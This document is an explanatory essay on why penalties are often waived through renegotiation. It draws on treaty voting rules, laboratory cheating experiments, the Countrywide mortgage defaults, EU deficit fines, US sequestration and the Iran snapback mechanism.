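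The minimum patience, δ, changes unevenly as c rises, because the number of punishers must be a whole number. At c = 3.5, three countries can punish, and δ must be at least 0.83. At c = 3.9, a fourth punisher would still lose, and three are enough only if δ is at least 0.97. At c = 4.1, a fourth country can join in, and the minimum δ drops to 0.78. *An international agreement with full participation*, by Kratzsch, Sieg and Stegemann, found a similar jump for greenhouse gases that build up in the atmosphere, and found that a treaty is easier to reach if the gas lingers. *International environmental agreements between asymmetric countries* (Takashima, 2018) found that when there are two types of country, stability depends on how their benefit-cost ratios compare, not on how many countries of each type there are.

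### How many votes a waiver needs

Barrett and his successors study almost the same punishments but differ on how many innocent countries must consent before an offender is forgiven. Barrett's limit applies if the consent of any one innocent country is enough, and disappears if all of them must consent. Treaties could also require a number in between.

Each time a member withholds restraint, that member saves c and every member loses b. However the members arrange the punishment, at most c/b of them can therefore come out ahead. The punishment survives only if those members have enough votes to block a waiver. If a waiver needs q of the N votes, N − q + 1 members can block it, so the condition is

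N − q + 1 ≤ c/b.

With c/b = 3.5, at most three members gain, which gives the following limits.

| Consent needed for a waiver | Largest treaty that deters offences |
|---|---|
| **The offender and any one other member** | 4 |
| **More than half of the members** | 6 |
| **At least two thirds of the members** | 8 |
| **All members** | No limit |

In the treaty with ten members, the offender and the six bystanders can outvote the three punishers even under the two-thirds rule. Removing the offender's vote raises the two middle limits by only one. A treaty with 190 members would have to require 188 votes for a waiver to let three punishers block it. A threshold that sounds high, such as the large fraction of signatures needed to change the rules on some proposed AI chips, may therefore give a penalty little protection.

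In a large treaty, the share of members needed to block a waiver must be no greater than c/(bN), the cost of one country's restraint divided by its benefit to all members. If the cost is half the benefit, requiring a simple majority for a waiver is roughly enough. If it is a tenth, a waiver must require more than nine tenths of the votes. Barrett's pessimism still holds in a milder form, because the treaties with the greatest benefits relative to their costs are the easiest to undermine by voting for a waiver.

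Unanimity works because it gives a veto to the countries that gain from the punishment, but they might sell it. Each of the three punishers gains only 0.5, so 1.5 would buy them all off, and the six bystanders would pay that to avoid losing 18. The offender would then keep its gain of 2.5 and pay nothing. To preserve deterrence, the punishers would have to insist that the offender itself pay at least 2.78, and the most it would pay to escape punishment is 3.

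A treaty that requires unanimity for waivers can still allow amendments by majority vote. Members could let a majority change next year's targets, as long as it could not shorten a punishment already under way.

### Making every innocent member gain

A treaty depends less on its voting rule if the punishment benefits all the innocent members. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou, in *Keeping climate in check*, designed such a punishment for countries that can contribute any amount. They keep the total contribution fixed and shift part of the burden to whoever fell short:

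new liability = target + α × (own shortfall − average shortfall).

Their example is a garden that Alice, Berta and Celia farm together, sharing the harvest equally. Suppose Berta leaves 3 square metres of her share unfarmed, and let α be 1.5. The average shortfall is 1, so next year Berta must farm 3 extra square metres, while Alice and Celia each farm 1.5 less. If Berta does, everyone then returns to the original targets. Her next shortfall is measured from the new liability, so if she again farms 3 square metres less than her original target, she will be 6 short and will owe 6 extra the year after.

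The group already produces the total that is best for it, so no alternative can make everyone better off. The arrangement therefore passes Farrell and Maskin's strict test. Heitzig and colleagues also proved that if α is large enough, no group of countries can jointly gain by falling short while the rest follow the rule. If all countries benefit equally, an α of at least 1/δ is enough. This result partly answers Farrell and Maskin's worry about smaller groups.

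After one country commits an offence, all the others have less to do and lose nothing, so they would vote against a waiver under any ordinary voting rule. But a bloc with enough votes could fall short together and then grant itself a waiver. The proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that the countries outside the bloc keep to the treaty's rule.

Heitzig and colleagues used their result to criticise the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Under its compliance rules, a country that missed its target had to make up 1.3 times the shortfall in the next period. In their model, this pushes total emissions cuts above the best level, because the other countries' required cuts don't fall. All the countries, including the offender, would then prefer to agree on a smaller total and share the savings. A country could also escape the penalty by never making up its shortfall.

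Countries that are unsure what the best total is may later agree to change it, which Heitzig and colleagues regard as desirable. Even then, they would never all gain by ignoring a shortfall. The design does not settle how to divide the original targets, however, and it assumes that every country benefits from the others' efforts, can observe them, and pays the same unit cost, for example through a competitive market in emission permits. It may also require enormous contributions after a large shortfall. If liabilities are capped, the countries' patience matters again.

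### Whether states would carry out the punishment

In the treaty with few punishers, those countries have little reason to insist on the punishment. Since k must exceed c/b − 1, a punisher's gain from the round, c − bk, is always less than b, however many members the treaty has. In the example it is 0.5. If the offender could impose a tariff or withdraw a favour that hurt each punisher by more than that, all three would agree to a waiver. The models leave out such retaliation because countries in them can hurt one another only by dropping their restraint. States have many other ways to retaliate, and the bystanders, who lose 3 each, would also have a reason to put pressure on the punishers. The punishers lose more from a real offence than they gain by punishing it, but they would gain from punishing an offence that never happened, so they might be tempted to allege one.

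These treaties also depend on the offender returning to do penance. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) considers an offender that never cooperates again, in a game with a fixed number of rounds and a final reward for players who cooperate throughout. If some other players keep cooperating to limit the damage, the offender benefits from their efforts in every remaining round. The more players keep cooperating, the larger the final reward must be to deter the offence.

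Environmental treaties show little sign that states use such punishments. Abram and Antonia Chayes observed that treaties rarely authorise sanctions, and that states rarely impose them even when authorised. They argued that states comply because of a norm, without needing threats. Barrett replied that a credible threat deters offences, so it would not have to be carried out. That explains why states rarely impose sanctions, but not why so few treaties authorise them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued instead that states mostly sign treaties that require little of them and so need little enforcement.

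The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the main exception. It threatens trade restrictions against countries that stay out, and Barrett credits this threat with deterring free-riders and helping to enforce compliance. But he found that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country had, so the treaty depended less on this threat than a climate treaty would. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett warned that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might be neither credible nor legitimate. He recommended separate agreements for individual gases and sectors, each enforced in the way that suits it best.

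## Laboratory experiments on communication after an offence

The treaty experiment in Helland and Hovi's *Renegotiation Proofness and Climate Agreements* (2008) tested Barrett's theory only through its predictions about how many players would cooperate. When such predictions fail, it is hard to tell whether the subjects did not forgive offences as the model assumes or never worked out the strategies it describes. A more direct test is to let some subjects but not others talk after an offence, and compare how often the two groups cheat. Two pairs of economists have done this with similar games, and their results conflict.

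### Later talk and earlier promises

Andersson and Wengström (2012), in *Credible Communication and Cooperation*, used a two-stage game. As in Ray's example of two meetings, players could sustain cooperation in the first stage by threatening to answer an offence with a second-stage punishment that would leave both worse off. Some subjects could exchange messages only before the game, while others could also do so between the stages, when an offender might ask for forgiveness.

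Wengström (2007) reports in *Communication in Games and Decision Making under Risk* that subjects cooperated less in the first stage of a game if they could talk again before the second. Messages sent before the game also raised cooperation significantly less when subjects could talk again than when they could not. Both results fit the theory of renegotiation-proofness.

It is less clear whether early messages lost all or only part of their influence. The working paper, *Credible Communication and Cooperation* (2011), reported that early messages had a significant effect only when subjects could not talk later. The published article makes the weaker claim that later talk significantly reduced the effect.

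### Free conversation

Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, found the opposite. In their game, two players each choose a low, medium or high price in each of two periods. The table gives a player's payoff for each combination of prices.

| | Other chooses Low | Other chooses Medium | Other chooses High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Period 1: Low** | 15 | 54 | 54 |
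| **Period 1: Medium** | −24 | 45 | 114 |
| **Period 1: High** | −24 | −24 | 60 |
| **Period 2: Low** | 30 | 56 | 56 |
| **Period 2: Medium** | 4 | 90 | 96 |
| **Period 2: High** | 4 | 4 | 120 |

If both players choose High twice, each gets 60 + 120 = 180. A player who cheats by choosing Medium in the first period gets 114 and leaves the other with −24. In the second period, neither player can gain by departing alone from matching prices, whether these are low, medium or high. The cheater's total is 234 if both then choose High, 204 if both choose Medium and 144 if both choose Low. Only the threat of Low deters cheating, but carrying it out lowers the victim's payoff as much as the cheater's, since each gets 30 instead of the 120 they would get from High.

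Cooper and Kühn chose these payoffs to make the theoretical prediction as stark as possible. If the players can talk between the periods, they should agree on High whatever has happened, so nobody should cooperate in the first period. If both players choose Low when cheating is not forgiven, a player gains by cheating an honest partner whenever the chance of forgiveness is above 40 percent.

The subjects were 346 undergraduates at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio. They played the game up to 20 times, each time with a randomly chosen partner, and could not communicate in the first ten rounds. By the tenth round, 86 percent chose Low in the first period. Cooper and Kühn then let some groups communicate. One group could only suggest first-period prices. Another could also suggest second-period prices that depended on whether the players had kept to the first-period suggestion. Two more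 groups could chat freely, one only before the game and the other also between the periods. A fifth group still could not communicate.

All four kinds of communication raised cooperation at first. With fixed messages, cooperation then collapsed. This happened even in the group that could specify a punishment, where only 12 percent chose High in the first period of the last round. With chat only before the game, cooperation fell for several rounds and then recovered, and 72 percent chose High in the last round. With chat between the periods as well, cooperation was even higher and never declined.

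The next table compares the three groups that could threaten a punishment. The gain from cheating is the average total payoff of subjects who broke an agreement to choose High, minus the average for subjects who kept one.

| | Fixed messages with punishments | Chat before the game | Chat before and between periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subjects** | 74 | 64 | 76 |
| **Pairs that agreed on first-period prices** | 55% | 98% | 100% |
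| **Victims who still chose High after an offence** | 33% | 45% | 65% |
| **Gain from cheating, rounds 11–12** | 26 | 31 | 10 |
| **Gain from cheating, late rounds** | 43 | 12 | 35 |

The late rounds are 19 and 20, except in the group with two chats, where they are 15 and 16 because one session ended early.

The subjects with two chats renegotiated. After one player cheated, somebody proposed choosing High in 89 percent of the conversations, and 64 percent of those pairs then did so. When nobody proposed it, only 14 percent did. Victims were also more forgiving than in the group with a single chat, and the difference grew over time. In rounds 16 to 20, 75 percent of victims with two chats still chose High, compared with 39 percent of those with one. As a result, cheating was profitable in the later rounds, yet most subjects continued to keep their agreements.

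Subjects who expected to talk again also rarely threatened to choose Low after an offence. Such threats appeared in only 2 percent of first conversations in the group with two chats, compared with 14 percent of conversations in the group with one, where hearing a threat reduced the probability of cheating by 26 percentage points. The option to renegotiate therefore weakened financial punishment much as the theory predicts, but something else deterred the subjects from cheating.

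### What victims did with the second conversation

Cooper and Kühn attribute this result to victims using the conversation to tell cheaters off. After one-sided cheating, 73 percent of victims did so, often with insults that the instructions had asked them to avoid. One wrote: "you know, they shoot you for that in Texas." A reproach doesn't reduce the victim's earnings, so, unlike a low price, it remains available as a punishment even when both players would gain by cooperating again.

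This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, because nobody observed how the subjects whom reproaches supposedly deterred would react to one. Of the 76 subjects, 56 never received a reproach. They broke only 2 percent of their agreements, and they usually complained when others cheated them, which suggests that they would have disliked being reproached themselves. The other 20 broke 49 percent of their agreements, and reproaches did not reform them, since they cheated 52 percent of the time after receiving one. The difference between the groups also follows partly from how they are defined, because subjects who never cheat give nobody a reason to reproach them.

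The effects of threats that did not specify a punishment provide some further support. Hearing such a threat reduced the probability of cheating by about 25 percentage points in the group with two chats, but had no significant effect in the group with a single chat. Cooper and Kühn suggest that subjects understood these threats as warnings of an angry conversation.

The stakes were very small. A player who cheated and was forgiven gained 54 units, or about 42 cents at 130 units to the dollar. A student might well give up that amount to avoid being called a bad person. Cooper and Kühn also warn that the result depends on the mix of honest and dishonest people, which may differ in business, and on whether people regard breaking such a promise as wrong. Most people think lying is immoral but do not object to bluffing in poker. People who act for an organisation or negotiate for a government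 may also care more about their colleagues' opinion than about a rival's anger.

The comparison between the two chat groups also uses only three sessions per group. Cooper and Kühn's statistical tests account for repeated decisions by the same subject, but subjects who met in a session could influence one another. A session that started with unusually honest players might have stayed cooperative for that reason.

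### Why the two experiments differ

According to Cooper and Kühn, Andersson and Wengström's subjects chose from a limited set of messages. The subjects could use the later conversation to propose a fresh start but had little opportunity to express anger. If reproaches are what offset the damage from easier forgiveness, later talk should reduce cooperation when subjects cannot reproach each other.

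Cooper and Kühn checked this by adding a round of fixed messages between the periods to the treatment in which subjects could suggest punishments. Without free chat, the chance to renegotiate no longer increased cooperation, but it did not reduce it either, which leaves Andersson and Wengström's result unexplained. One reason may be that cooperation was already too low to fall much further. Even without the additional messages, 90 percent of the threats in this treatment were to choose Medium after an offence, which is too mild to deter cheating.

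Fixed messages may also have reduced cooperation because subjects could not bargain their way to an agreement. Cooper and Kühn later let subjects take turns sending fixed messages in *Communication and Cooperation* (2016). The subjects agreed much more often but did not cooperate more, because they still rarely agreed on a punishment strong enough to deter cheating. Cooper and Kühn concluded that choosing from a menu changes how people think about the game. The two original experiments therefore contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Later talk weakened cooperation when it consisted mainly of proposals, and strengthened it when people could say whatever they liked.

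### Refusing to forgive

Even with two chats, about a third of victims did not choose High after an offence. They would not knowingly meet the same partner again, so they had no reputation to protect. If both players had chosen High, the victim would have earned 120, the highest payoff in the second period. Some victims apparently preferred to punish the cheater at their own expense.

But a victim might also refuse out of distrust. A player who chooses High gets only 4 if the other chooses Medium, whereas Medium is much safer. If the cheater will choose either Medium or High, the victim gains by choosing High only when the probability that the cheater does the same is above 78 percent. A victim may not be that confident in somebody who has just broken a promise. Rabin modelled this suspicion, which can protect a punishment from renegotiation even if the victim has no desire for revenge. Cooper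 and Kühn's data do not fully separate the two motives. Victims who reproached the cheater chose a price other than High 42 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for victims who did not. That suggests anger, although angry people probably also feel less trust.

The ultimatum game removes most of this ambiguity. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player, the responder, rejects the proposal, both get nothing. Since a responder who accepts is certain to be paid, distrust can't explain a rejection. People often reject offers they consider unfair. Cooper and Kühn cite an experiment by Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser in which responders rejected fewer offers if they could send the proposer a message. Apparently, some responders no longer needed to destroy the money once they could express their anger. A conversation after an offence may therefore make people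 more willing to waive a costly penalty, though it also makes offending less pleasant.

### Fairness in contract renegotiation

Experiments on contracts also suggest that an earlier agreement still influences people when both sides could gain by replacing it. In *Can Contracts Solve the Hold-up Problem?* (2011), an experiment with 960 participants, Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz studied investments that benefit the other party, as in Maskin and Moore's example of the seller. Some pairs had an option contract, which lets one party decide whether to trade at a price fixed in advance. In theory, renegotiation makes such a contract useless, as in that example, but participants invested significantly more when they had one.

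Hoppe and Schmitz suggested that a contract affects what people feel entitled to, as Hart and Moore had proposed in 2008. A party who demands a better price than the contract provides then seems to be taking what belongs to the other. Ernst Fehr, Oliver Hart and Christian Zehnder tested this idea in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011). Buyers could offer a contract with a fixed price or one that let them choose the price later within a range. Sellers could retaliate by lowering quality, at a small cost to themselves, and did so more often under the flexible contracts, where a low price could look like the buyer's choice to gain at their expense.

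In a 2015 follow-up, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder let the parties revise their contracts, and the basic pattern remained. The option to revise, even when unused, also changed how people judged an outcome. A party who could have agreed to a change but refused may seem less fair than one who never had the choice.

In *Reference Points, Social Norms, and Fairness in Contract Renegotiations* (2015), Björn Bartling and Klaus Schmidt compared renegotiation with bargaining without an earlier contract. Sellers had the same bargaining power in both cases but asked for smaller price increases when there was a contract to revise, so the old terms limited the new ones.

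In these experiments, both sides want to complete a trade, and neither is asking to escape a penalty for a deliberate breach. A sense of entitlement might matter even more after a breach, since the victim can regard the penalty as deserved. But it would matter less if the penalty hurt the victim badly, and the penalties in these experiments cost a few cents or dollars.

### Making conversation expensive

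If talk leads to forgiveness, a cartel might benefit from anything that discourages its members from talking. The economist Barbara McCutcheon made this argument in 1997 about antitrust laws, which expose firms to fines when they meet to discuss prices. Firms may accept that risk once to set up a cartel but not a second time to call off a punishment. The law would then help sustain the cartel by keeping the threat of punishment credible.

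In the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier sections, players may keep to a short punishment if meeting to cancel it would lower their payoffs enough. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the players punish an offence with one round of mutual cheating. Cancelling the punishment would be worth 2 to each player, while the agreement itself is worth 20 to each, compared with cheating in every round. If a meeting lowers each player's payoff by more than 2 but less than 20, they will meet to make the agreement but not to waive the punishment. If it lowers each payoff by more than 20, they will not make the agreement at all. When the punishment is endless mutual cheating, cancelling it is also worth 20, so any loss large enough to prevent forgiveness would also have prevented the first meeting.

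Andersson and Wengström tested McCutcheon's argument in 2007. Pairs of subjects played a repeated Bertrand game in which sending messages was free, cheap or expensive. When messages cost money, subjects sent fewer of them, charged significantly higher prices and kept their agreements more reliably, as Andersson (2008) reports in *Bargaining and Communication in Games*. McCutcheon's argument implies this outcome, but Andersson writes that the results do not support her mechanism. Costly messages may have helped for another reason, such as subjects taking a proposal more seriously when the sender had paid to make it.

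The Bertrand game is also a poor setting in which to look for the mechanism, because when prices move in steps, collusion survives renegotiation even if talking is free. Wengström says this is why the two economists turned to the simpler two-stage game. But in that game they varied whether subjects could talk again, not how much talking cost.

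## Observed cases: forgiven loans, budget rules and United Nations sanctions

Homeowners and governments face much larger penalties than students in a laboratory, and they can sometimes foresee that a penalty will probably be cancelled. In one lending case, economists could measure how this changed behaviour. The political cases have no comparison group, so they show more about who cancels penalties, and why, than about deterrence.

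### Homeowners who expected a waiver

When a homeowner stops paying a mortgage, the lender can take the house and sell it. But a forced sale may bring in less than the borrower could have paid on easier terms, so both sides may prefer a lower interest rate to a foreclosure.

In 2008 a group of lawsuits led to something close to an experiment on whether borrowers will miss payments to get easier terms. The attorneys general of California and Illinois, followed by those of more than thirty other states, sued the mortgage company Countrywide for deceptive lending. Countrywide settled on 6 October and agreed to offer easier terms on the subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit records) that it managed. Borrowers qualified mainly by being at least sixty days behind. Some could have their low introductory interest rate restored for five years without proving their income. Newspapers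 reported the settlement immediately, but the offers would not begin until December, so borrowers who were up to date had time to miss two payments.

*Mortgage Modification and Strategic Behavior* (Mayer, Morrison and colleagues, 2014) compared Countrywide's borrowers with people who had similar loans managed by other companies. After the announcement, Countrywide's monthly rate of new defaults rose by more than 0.54 percentage points relative to the comparison group, an increase of 10 percent.

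Some of these borrowers might have defaulted soon anyway. In an earlier version, which had a slightly higher overall estimate of 13 percent, Mayer, Morrison and colleagues (2011) looked for people who could easily have kept paying. The table groups Countrywide borrowers by how many monthly mortgage payments they could still have charged to their credit cards. A default here means going from up to date to sixty days behind.

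| Spare credit | Monthly defaults before the settlement | Increase relative to the comparison group | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five payments or more** | 3.0% | 0.62 points | 21% |
| **Two to four payments** | 3.9% | 0.48 points | 12% |
| **One payment or none** | 5.5% | 0.66 points | 12% |

Mayer and colleagues emphasise that the effect was largest among the borrowers least likely to default otherwise. This is true in relative terms, but in percentage points defaults rose about as much among people with plenty of spare credit as among people with almost none, who defaulted more often to begin with. Still, a borrower who could have covered five more payments was probably not forced to stop.

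The bills that borrowers kept paying are better evidence that some defaulted deliberately. Countrywide's borrowers did not fall behind on their credit cards more than the comparison group did. But the probability that they would default on their main mortgage while keeping up with a second one, which the settlement did not cover, rose by about 57 percent. Someone who had lost a job would be more likely to fall behind on everything. Among fixed-rate mortgages, defaults rose on the subprime loans that were eligible for relief but not on the better loans that were ineligible. On an internet forum, some borrowers wrote that they had skipped payments to qualify.

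Defaults among Countrywide's borrowers had already begun to rise relative to the comparison group in the months before the settlement, so an existing trend may explain part of the later increase. But Mayer and colleagues found no significant earlier rise among borrowers with the most spare credit or among those whose homes were worth more than their debts. The effect was also brief, and was no longer statistically significant by January and February 2009.

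The increase in defaults was also small. An extra 0.54 percentage points a month for three months is fewer than two additional defaults per hundred borrowers. Many more would have stopped paying if they had cared only about money and been sure of getting a better loan. But missed payments damage a credit record, and some people think it wrong to default on purpose. Countrywide had also reserved the right to tighten the rules if it noticed many intentional defaults, although few borrowers seem to have known this.

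Most defaults in the housing crisis were probably not calculated. Ganong and Noel (2023) studied borrowers who owed more than their homes were worth and attributed 70 percent of their defaults entirely to adverse life events and only 6 percent to the fall in the home's value alone. Defaulting because a home has lost value also differs from the motive in the Countrywide study, since a person may abandon a worthless investment without hoping for forgiveness. Still, the findings suggest that a lender who refused all waivers would mostly punish people who could not pay.

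Countrywide could grant waivers on most of these loans, but it had sold many of them to investors, who would share the losses from foreclosure with the borrowers. A lender can limit abuse by checking each borrower's circumstances first, as a federal programme did from 2009. But such checks take time, and some borrowers may lose their homes while they wait.

### Borrowing from lenders who find it hard to agree

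A firm can reduce its temptation to default by borrowing from several lenders, because more people would then have to agree to a waiver. *Optimal Debt Structure and the Number of Creditors* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1996) argued that this discipline has a drawback when the firm cannot avoid defaulting.

Suppose a firm owes 45 and has the money, but its manager could hide it and claim that the firm is broke. The firm's equipment is worth 60 to the manager, who knows how to use it, and 20 to anyone else. After a default, the creditors can sell the equipment for 20 or let the manager keep it in return for a payment. Leaving it with the manager saves 40, which is split equally among everyone whose consent is needed.

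A single creditor would receive 20 + 20 = 40. The manager could therefore escape a debt of 45 by paying 40, so defaulting is worthwhile. If there are two creditors and both must agree, each gets a third of the saving, and together they receive 20 + 26.7 = 46.7. The manager now does better to repay the debt. With n creditors, the price of keeping the equipment is

20 + 40n/(n + 1),

which rises towards 60 as their number grows.

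Now suppose the firm really has run out of money, so the manager cannot buy anything back. Another firm could earn 30 with the equipment but would have to spend 4 on inspecting it first. With one creditor, selling to that firm would create a gain of 10 over the 20 the equipment would otherwise fetch. The buyer would get half the gain, or 5, which is enough to cover the inspection. With two creditors, the buyer would get only 3.3, so it would not inspect the equipment, and the creditors would sell it for 20 to someone who has less use for it. By this reasoning, a firm that is unlikely to run out of money through bad luck has more to gain from having many creditors.

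Bolton and Scharfstein also analysed the voting rules creditors use when they renegotiate. A rule that lets some creditors bind the others makes it easier to rescue an unlucky firm, but also to forgive a dishonest one, as in the treaties with many members.

The first step of the argument has good support. *The Design of Corporate Debt Structure and Bankruptcy* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2010) cites studies that found substantial obstacles to renegotiating corporate debt, and these obstacles grew with the number of creditors. The same seems to hold for mortgages. Mayer and colleagues cite research showing that lenders foreclosed less often on delinquent loans kept by banks than on similar loans packaged and sold to investors.

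This does not establish that borrowers with scattered creditors default less, because a homeowner may not know who owns the loan. Theorists also disagree about the direction of the effect. In some models, having several creditors makes a firm more tempted to default.

### Finance ministers who judge one another

The countries that use the euro have promised to avoid deficits above 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), because heavy borrowing by one of them can harm the rest. Under the Stability and Growth Pact, a country that breaks this promise faces a series of recommendations and deadlines, known as the excessive deficit procedure. The last stage is a sanction, originally a deposit that earned no interest and turned into a fine after two years. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes each step, and the member states' finance ministers, meeting as the Council, decide.

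In November 2003 France and Germany were one step away from sanctions. The Commission had concluded that France had not taken effective action and that Germany's measures had become inadequate, so it asked the ministers to give both countries formal notice to cut their deficits. Approval required two thirds of the votes of the euro countries, excluding the country concerned, so France and Germany could each vote on the other's case (Dutzler and Hable, 2005, *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*).

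Neither proposal got enough votes. Dutzler and Hable attribute this mainly to mutual support between countries with excessive deficits and countries that expected to have them. Slightly more than a third of the votes was enough to stop the procedure, so forgiveness did not require a majority.

The ministers then adopted their own conclusions, which put both procedures on hold as long as the two countries kept certain commitments. These were only slightly softer than what the Commission wanted. France would reduce its deficit by 0.8 percent of GDP the following year instead of 1 percent, and Germany by 0.6 percent instead of 0.8. Both would have until 2005 to get below the limit, as the Commission had also proposed. Dutzler and Hable argue that the ministers objected more to the prospect of sanctions than to the required cuts.

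The Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled the conclusions because the ministers had changed their earlier recommendations without a new Commission proposal and had suspended the procedures in a way the rules did not allow. But the court would not review the ministers' failure to reach a majority. As the economist Daniel Gros told Voice of America, the Council still made the final decision on fines.

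Fines under the original rules would have gone to the euro countries without excessive deficits, so formally this was a transfer penalty. The recipients could still lose by insisting on it, because their share of a distant fine was small compared with the damage from a quarrel with the two largest economies in the euro area. Ministers who expected deficits of their own also had a reason to keep the penalty weak. The Council gave the court a more innocent explanation, that growth had deteriorated so much that its original recommendations were obsolete.

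After the debt crisis that began in 2009, the EU reversed the voting rule for fines to stop governments from protecting one another. From 2011, a fine proposed by the Commission would take effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it.

The new rule was tested in July 2016, when the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. According to the European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016), this finding legally obliged the Commission to propose fines, but it could also recommend cancelling them, and it did. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016) reports that the ministers decided not to reverse the proposal. The rule was supposed to protect fines, but it had moved much of the power to forgive them from the ministers to the Commission, and in this case it protected a waiver.

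The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) gives unusually frank reasons for not fining Portugal. The fine would normally have been 0.2 percent of GDP, or about €359 million. The decision finds no exceptional economic circumstances that would justify reducing it, and rejects Portugal's argument that a fine would make the deficit harder to correct, on the grounds that the amount was too small to do so. It then cancels the whole fine, citing Portugal's earlier cuts and its promises of further cuts and reforms.

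Between 2010 and 2014, Portugal cut its deficit by more than 5 percent of GDP, excluding one-off measures. For most of that time it was also relying on €78 billion in international loans, which came with their own programme of cuts and reforms. The Council notes that progress stalled after the programme ended in 2014. Spain left a financial assistance programme in the same year and relaxed its budget in 2015. The timing suggests that both governments responded more to their lenders than to the threat of a fine.

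They also had little reason to believe in the deadlines. Spain's first deadline for correcting its deficit was 2012. The Council moved it to 2013, then 2014, then 2016, and, when it cancelled the fine, to 2018. Portugal's deadline moved from 2013 to 2016 in three steps. Some of these extensions followed severe recessions, when insisting on the original date could have made matters worse. But in 2016, Public Finance Focus' *EU agrees to waive fiscal fines for Spain and Portugal* reported that Spain had missed every target under the procedure.

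The EU has still never fined a country for an excessive deficit. ACTMedia's *European Commission suspends procedure on excessive deficit in Romania's case* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the Commission left the procedures against eight countries suspended, including those against France and Italy. Unlike in 2003, suspension now usually means that a country is complying, so it does not cancel a penalty. In its 2026 Spring Semester Package (European Commission, 2026), the Commission had found that these eight countries were taking effective action. An earlier European Commission package explains that a country in this position remains bound by the Council's recommendation and that its procedure stays open.

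The Commission also proposed escalating the procedures against Bulgaria and Hungary because of a significant risk that both would miss this year's requirements, according to Budapest Business Journal's *EU Commission Proposes Escalating Hungary's Excessive Deficit Procedure* (2026). Haberler's *AB Komisyonu Bulgaristan ve Macaristan'a yönelik yaptırım adımını önerdi* (2026) reports that if the Council agrees, the EU will begin the process of suspending funds to the two countries. For governments that rely on those funds, this could be a more serious threat than a fine of 0.2 percent of GDP.

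### A legislature that penalises itself

Under United States budget law, when Congress exceeds certain limits, the president must cut many programmes by a uniform percentage, a process called sequestration. These automatic cuts are deliberately crude, so that both parties will prefer to respect the limits. But Congress can exceed a limit and then pass a law to cancel the cuts.

The first such law, in 1985, set deficit targets meant to balance the budget by 1991. Cuts of $11.7 billion took effect in 1986. The following year, Congress postponed the balanced budget to 1993. In 1990, the law would have required cuts of about $85 billion. Congress was unwilling to accept cuts that large, so it replaced the system with different limits.

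A 2010 US law requires the government to keep a running tally of how new tax and benefit laws affect the deficit. If the tally shows a net cost when Congress finishes its work for the year, spending cuts must follow. Congress has cancelled or postponed every cut that the law would have triggered. In December 2017, President Trump signed a large tax cut and, on the same day, another law that excluded it from the tally. Congress twice postponed the cuts due after the pandemic relief act of 2021, and prevented cuts again in December 2024. The tax and spending law of July 2025 was expected to add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, but the law that ended a government shutdown that November prevented the resulting cuts.

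The opposition could have stopped some of these waivers. The tax laws of 2017 and 2025 passed under a special procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate, but cancelling the resulting spending cuts required 60 of the 100 votes. Democrats had opposed both laws, but their power to block a waiver was of little use because they too would have lost from enforcement. The cuts would have fallen on programmes such as Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older people, which Democrats wanted to protect at least as much as Republicans did.

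One set of cuts did take effect. In 2011 Congress told a twelve-member committee to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings over ten years and threatened automatic cuts to defence and domestic programmes if it failed. The committee failed, and although Congress delayed the cuts by two months, about $85 billion of them began in March 2013. Both parties had described the cuts as bad policy, but they could not agree on a replacement. Many Republicans wanted to cut spending elsewhere, while Democrats wanted higher taxes as part of the savings. Some Republicans also preferred crude cuts to no cuts, so they would not have supported cancelling the cuts outright.

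Congress weakened even this penalty, raising the spending limits for every year from 2014 to 2021 in four agreements between 2013 and 2019. A 2 percent cut in Medicare payments lasted longer. Congress suspended it during the pandemic but later restored it, and has repeatedly extended it to help pay for other laws, which gave legislators a reason to keep it.

It is hard to say how much these threats changed behaviour. The 2011 threat did not produce the agreement it was designed to force. The budget was in surplus from 1998 to 2001 under a predecessor of the 2010 act, but the economy was also booming. Legislators sometimes pair a new benefit with savings so that it does not add to the tally, but both chambers also have their own rules that encourage this, and the most expensive laws of the past decade passed anyway.

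### Sanctions that return without a vote to restore them

The nuclear agreement with Iran used a different method to protect a penalty. In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme. In return, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran. If Iran broke the agreement, the Council would normally have needed a new resolution to restore the sanctions, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

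Resolution 2231, which put the arrangement into effect, reversed this through a mechanism that became known as snapback. Any state taking part in the agreement could notify the Council of a serious violation. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within thirty days to continue the relief. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so France, the United Kingdom or the United States could block it alone.

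The snapback threat was safe from a joint waiver, but it still depended on a state being willing to carry it out. Iran began to exceed the agreed limits in 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021, although the agreement allowed only 3.67 percent. The European governments waited until 2025 to use snapback because they hoped to revive the agreement and feared that Iran would respond by restricting inspections.

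The United States had tried to trigger snapback earlier, in 2020. It had left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, but it claimed that it could still use the mechanism because the resolution listed it as a participant. Nearly all the other Council members rejected this claim, and the Council took no action. Even when a rule is automatic, somebody still has to decide whether the notification that starts it is valid.

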